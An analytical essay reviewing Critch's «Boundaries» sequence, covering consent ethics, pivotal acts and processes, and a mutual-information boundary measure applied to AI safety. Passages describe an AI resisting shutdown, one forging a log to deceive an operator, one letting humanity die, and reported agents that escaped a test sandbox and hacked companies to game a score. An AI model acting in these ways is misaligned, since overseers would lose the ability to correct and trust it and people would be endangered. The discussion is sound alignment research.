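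The commenter's last example was killing Hitler in 1940. The other participant wondered whether the theory might need a principle like "minimize net boundary violations", but disliked how close that came to utilitarianism. The worry is justified, since such a principle would also let the surgeon kill one patient to prevent two murders. A narrower exception, allowing force against someone who is violating other people's boundaries, would be enough to permit killing Hitler without permitting the surgeon to kill the patient.

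The commenter also described an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, though the AI never physically attacks anyone. The participant suggested that breaking a promise of support would be a kind of theft, but this applies only if the AI made such a promise. Meacham's conditions help a little more, because people who accepted each step without knowing about the last one were not informed.

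But suppose the AI told them from the start that it might stop, and they went ahead anyway. Then they consented and nobody crossed a boundary, but the AI still did something monstrous by letting them die when it could have kept the machines running. A consequentialist can immediately explain why this was wrong. The commenter has the stronger argument here, because respect for boundaries must be paired with at least some duty to help.

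### A refusal with no effects

In most of these cases, a sophisticated consequentialist and a defender of consent would do the same thing. Telling them apart requires a case in which ignoring consent has no bad effects. Liberty Fund (2024) discusses one in which somebody crosses the boundary of a comatose patient who will never suffer from it. A utilitarian might say that consent matters only for conscious agents, that any value it has beyond that is "mysterious at best", and that people who find the case disturbing should lock the doors of coma wards. Liberty Fund asks whether their unease would then be just a feeling of ickiness.

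Whether good consequences can override consent depends on whether consent matters in itself or only as a very reliable means to good results. Suppose a patient is treated without consent and ends up no worse off. If consent is only a means, nothing has gone wrong in this case, though a rule against such treatment may still be wise. If consent matters in itself, the patient has been wronged.

Critch does not take a clear side. In Part 3b he treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, which sounds like the second view, but the reason he gives in Part 3a sounds more like the first. He speculates that living systems which share a space tend to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries, because they can all identify them. He writes "I think there's a theorem here" but doesn't offer one. His idea would explain why respect for boundaries is common and useful among creatures that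 have to get along, but not why it would apply to a comatose patient, who isn't coordinating with anyone.

Critch's definition classifies the case as a violation because the patient's own way of deciding played no part in it. But it also classifies a surgeon's operation on an unconscious stranger after a car crash as a violation. The two cases differ in what the patient would have agreed to, since nearly everyone would want the operation and hardly anyone would want what was done in the first case. Distinguishing them this way gives weight to what the patient would have said even where it makes no difference to how anyone's life goes, and a utilitarian who thinks consent is only a means has no reason to do that.

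## What the idea adds to AI safety

Two of the eight trends in Part 2 are about AI. The sixth trend is an interest in pivotal acts. Critch thinks this interest is more typical of the rationalists around LessWrong than of effective altruists, though rationalist ideas have heavily influenced effective altruism. In the plan he heard most often, the first team to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, uses it to shut down everyone else's AGI projects by force. In Part 2, Critch says only that such a plan would violate a lot of boundaries. He gives his reasons in an earlier post.

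### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Critch published that post, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, in April 2022. The force he has in mind needn't hurt anyone. A team might hack its rivals and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, run mass media campaigns to get them closed down, or just threaten to do such things. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured something like this.

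They reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first team to build it safely lets the others carry on, one of them will eventually build it unsafely. They concluded that the first team should destroy the others' hardware. Critch more or less accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, because the team doesn't have to do everything itself. Well before it has AGI, it can show its capabilities to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them, and those outsiders can help to regulate.

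Something similar happened in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found and exploited security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

Critch also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. A team with that intention has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions and, as the team grows, to trust each other. If they ever get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Staff who leave will tell rivals about the plan, and the frightened rivals will race harder.

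The bargaining theory in Part 1 helps explain the racing. Suppose a cautious lab would keep a business worth 40 even if a rival reached AGI first, while racing would leave it with 30 on average, so it stays cautious. If the rival plans to destroy every other lab when it wins, caution is worth 0, and the lab races. The rival has made the lab's fallback unsafe without attacking anyone.

Critch doesn't object to the hardware-destroying technology itself. He thinks humanity should have some way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022) develops this view into an alternative. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal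 act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. Critch expects the process to be safer, because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier, because it would cause less alarm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, was unimpressed. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had written about using AI to "burn all GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on), and had chosen that blunt phrase to be frank that such plans are scary. He thought Critch's wording sounded milder only because it was vague.

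I think Yudkowsky has found a gap in Critch's argument. If a country refuses to have its computers monitored, monitoring them violates its border whether one lab does it or thirty governments do. A pivotal process gives more parties a say, but it respects boundaries only if those parties include the people it acts on. Critch writes of regulation by "a broader base of consensual actors", which leaves open what to do about actors who don't consent.

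Some readers thought the dispute was about facts. One commenter on the April post said that supporters of pivotal acts have considered outside help but don't expect to get any. The commenter argued that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan for someone who can't persuade the United Nations to care. Under Part 2, the commenter Noosphere89 traced the interest in pivotal acts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's belief in a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People could improve safety gradually in a soft takeoff, but they might need to do something drastic in a hard one.

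The reader who asked for a T-shaped post predicted that the sequence wouldn't address the main disagreements about pivotal acts. Critch replied that this was correct by default, though he could be persuaded otherwise. The reader then predicted that Critch would write a post comparing boundaries with pivotal acts, but that it wouldn't make boundaries seem like a particularly key term. Neither Part 3a nor Part 3b makes the comparison. The reader was probably right anyway, since boundaries help explain the downsides of a pivotal act but don't help predict how fast AI will improve or whether governments will listen.

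### Why AI labs resist

The seventh trend concerns effective altruists who take jobs at AI labs and try to interest their employers in saving the world. Critch's impression is that they often end up frustrated, though he admits he has no great written sources for this. He suggests that a major reason is that the labs sense that taking on the whole world's safety would violate a lot of boundaries. In his experience, it is easier to persuade people to play a part in a pivotal process.

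Noosphere89 thought money was a simpler explanation. If a company like DeepMind took the safety arguments seriously, Noosphere89 argued, it would have to dismiss the groups that make its AI more capable, with billions or even trillions of dollars at stake. Another reader agreed and asked which boundaries Critch meant. This reader said an unwillingness to sacrifice profit can always be described as an unwillingness to cross some boundary, but didn't see what that added to common sense. Noosphere89 later became much more optimistic about AI, putting the chance that humanity isn't doomed by default at 75–80%, but still thought something like the original comment was true.

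Events in 2026 offer a rough test, because a lab that slows down its own work doesn't cross anybody else's boundary. If it still won't slow down, something other than a fear of overstepping must be stopping it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to make slowing down possible. They said that "intense competitive pressure", as quoted by Axios, kept any lab from slowing down alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called the commercial race to the bottom "very real", but maintained that a responsible company can lead others to do better.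 Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This favours Noosphere89's explanation, though "competition" may be a better word than "profit". Amodei shows little fear of overstepping, since he openly wants to change how the whole industry behaves. The evidence supports Critch more on recruitment, because Amodei and the employees are asking for a joint effort by companies and governments, which is close to a pivotal process.

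### How to measure a boundary

The technical half of the sequence doesn't depend on whether Critch is right about labs. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the interior of a living system, which he calls its viscera;
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls, like Alex's eyes and ears;
- A, the active boundary, which the interior mostly controls, like Alex's hands and voice;
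- E, the environment, meaning everything else.

If the boundary is perfect, the environment can affect Alex's interior only by way of P, and his interior can affect the environment only by way of A. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leak with mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. Writing V′ and A′ for the interior and active boundary one step later, the inward leak, or infiltration, at a given moment is

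I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Infiltration at a given moment is how much knowing the current state of the environment helps you predict Alex's next interior state and next action, if you already know his current interior and whole boundary. Critch then combines the values for all moments, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. A scanner that read Alex's thoughts without his doing or saying anything would cause exfiltration.

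Suppose the environment contains a fair coin that has just landed, and nothing in Alex's present state gives away the result. If an implant copies the result straight into his brain, infiltration is 1 bit. If the implant gets it wrong 11% of the time, the uncertainty that remains is

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5

so infiltration is about 0.5 bit. If Alex simply looks at the coin, the result reaches his eyes first and his brain afterwards. Once you know the state of his eyes, the coin tells you nothing more about what he will think next, so infiltration is 0.

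The measure would also be 0 if a friend lied to Alex about the coin, because the lie would reach him entirely through his ears. It is the same for a fraudster who talks him out of his savings as for an honest adviser. But it is above 0 for a surgeon operating at Alex's request, since once the incision is open the surgeon's movements affect his organs directly. The measure by itself therefore doesn't account for consent, so Critch has to add the distinction he draws with the two paramecia between crossing a boundary and violating it.

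The measure also doesn't account for how much harm an intrusion does, and it gives little weight to rare ones. If the implant fires at random on one day in a hundred, infiltration is only about 0.08 bits a day, even if firing would kill Alex. Averaging over time can almost hide a single disaster that taking the maximum would show.

One reader ran into a related problem with Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike patterns glide about. If a glider is alone in its world, many arbitrary ways of dividing up that world will show almost no infiltration, because nothing happens that could cause it. Someone has to decide which dangers to include in the simulation. The reader concluded that a definition should start from the stable mechanisms in a world and be based on what would happen if someone intervened on them.

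Scott Garrabrant, a researcher whose theory of agents Critch had drawn on, called Part 3a his favourite thing he had read on LessWrong in the past year. But he doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since some of it may be under the control of both sides and the rest under the control of neither. Critch thought one could use the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit, to assign each feature to the side with more influence on it.

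### Correcting an AI and limiting its impact

In Part 3b, Critch applies the idea to several known problems in AI alignment. One is corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Critch thinks such an AI must open its own boundary, letting people reach into its workings to shut it down, stop an action before it happens or rewrite its code. It must also respect their boundaries by not interfering with their ability to decide whether to do these things, a requirement Critch credits Garrabrant with suggesting.

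This describes corrigibility well, but it doesn't explain why the AI should open up while the humans stay closed. Critch defines a living system as one whose decisions help it to keep existing as the same kind of system, and an AI that resists being switched off would fit that definition rather well. If boundaries deserved respect just for being boundaries, such an AI could claim the same protection. There must be another reason to treat it differently, such as that people built it and don't yet know whether they can trust it.

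Infiltration doesn't help much with the human side either. Suppose an operator is about to shut down an AI. The AI could truthfully warn her that she will lose a day's work, or it could show her a forged log in which everything looks fine. Both messages reach her through her eyes, so both score 0 on infiltration, but only the forged log interferes with her judgement in the way Critch wants to rule out.

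The idea seems more useful for limiting an AI's impact. Alignment researchers want an AI to stop when it has done enough and before it does too much, but both limits are hard to define. Critch suggests that "enough" usually means enough to keep some living or life-supporting system going, while "too much" often means violating the boundary of another such system. For example, an AI in charge of a highway should repair the road well enough that it doesn't damage cars or injure the people in them, and then stop. It shouldn't destroy a beautiful park to build a detour.

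A recent incident shows how this differs from limiting damage. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei, who took the incident very seriously, noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A penalty proportional to the damage would therefore have been small, but a rule against breaking through other people's firewalls would have forbidden the attack.

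### Are boundaries Markov blankets?

Critch calls his boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest, so that once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. In November 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski objected in a post called "Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets".

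A Markov blanket is normally a fixed set of variables, which is a difficulty because agents move. Suppose each variable describes one small region of space. When Alex walks from the kitchen into the hall, the regions around his skin change, so no fixed set of regions separates him from the world all day.

The answer in the comments was to choose better variables, such as "whatever is happening at Alex's skin", wherever he is. The same variables then surround him all day. Demski gave up the general claim and added "Unless they're non-causal; see comments" to the title, as Chipmonk's list shows. The qualification is needed because the new variables don't correspond to fixed places in the physical chain of cause and effect, so it is less clear what intervening on one would mean.

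Critch's definition allowed this answer from the beginning. In Part 3a he says that the four parts of the world needn't be distinct regions of space, and he requires only approximate separation. Garrabrant had also urged him to think of boundaries as features of the world rather than as sets of nodes in a diagram.

### Later research

David Dalrymple (davidad) made the most ambitious use of boundaries in his December 2022 proposal for building powerful AI safely, which includes checking the AI's plans against a formal safety specification. The specification wouldn't need to contain all human values. He hoped that a short list of things to avoid, mostly boundary violations, would be enough to make human extinction unlikely. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes an explanation that the proposal could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer,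 because cancer develops inside a person's own boundary. The AI that runs the whole economy and then lets the machines stop is a harder case for the proposal, since everyone would die without any obvious violation.

Chris Lakin, who also posts as Chipmonk, put together that compilation in May 2023 and later organised workshops. In November 2023, Lakin announced one on the concept of boundaries, and a retrospective on another, about the mathematics of boundaries, appeared in May 2024.

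People still cite the sequence, though less often. Gunnar Zarncke's "Unsupervised Agent Discovery" (December 2025) links to Part 3a, as does "An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents" (March 2026). "Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy" (March 2026) links to Part 1.

Part 2 has had much less influence on this research. When davidad explained his optimism, he cited the work of Critch and Garrabrant on formalising boundaries, which is the subject of Part 3a. Lakin's compilation describes Part 2 in one line, as a post about boundaries in social systems. Critch himself makes the clearest technical use of Part 2. In Part 3a he says that a living system has a niche when its interior doesn't leak too much into the environment and the environment is hospitable enough for it to keep going, and refers back to Alex's search for a job that suits him.
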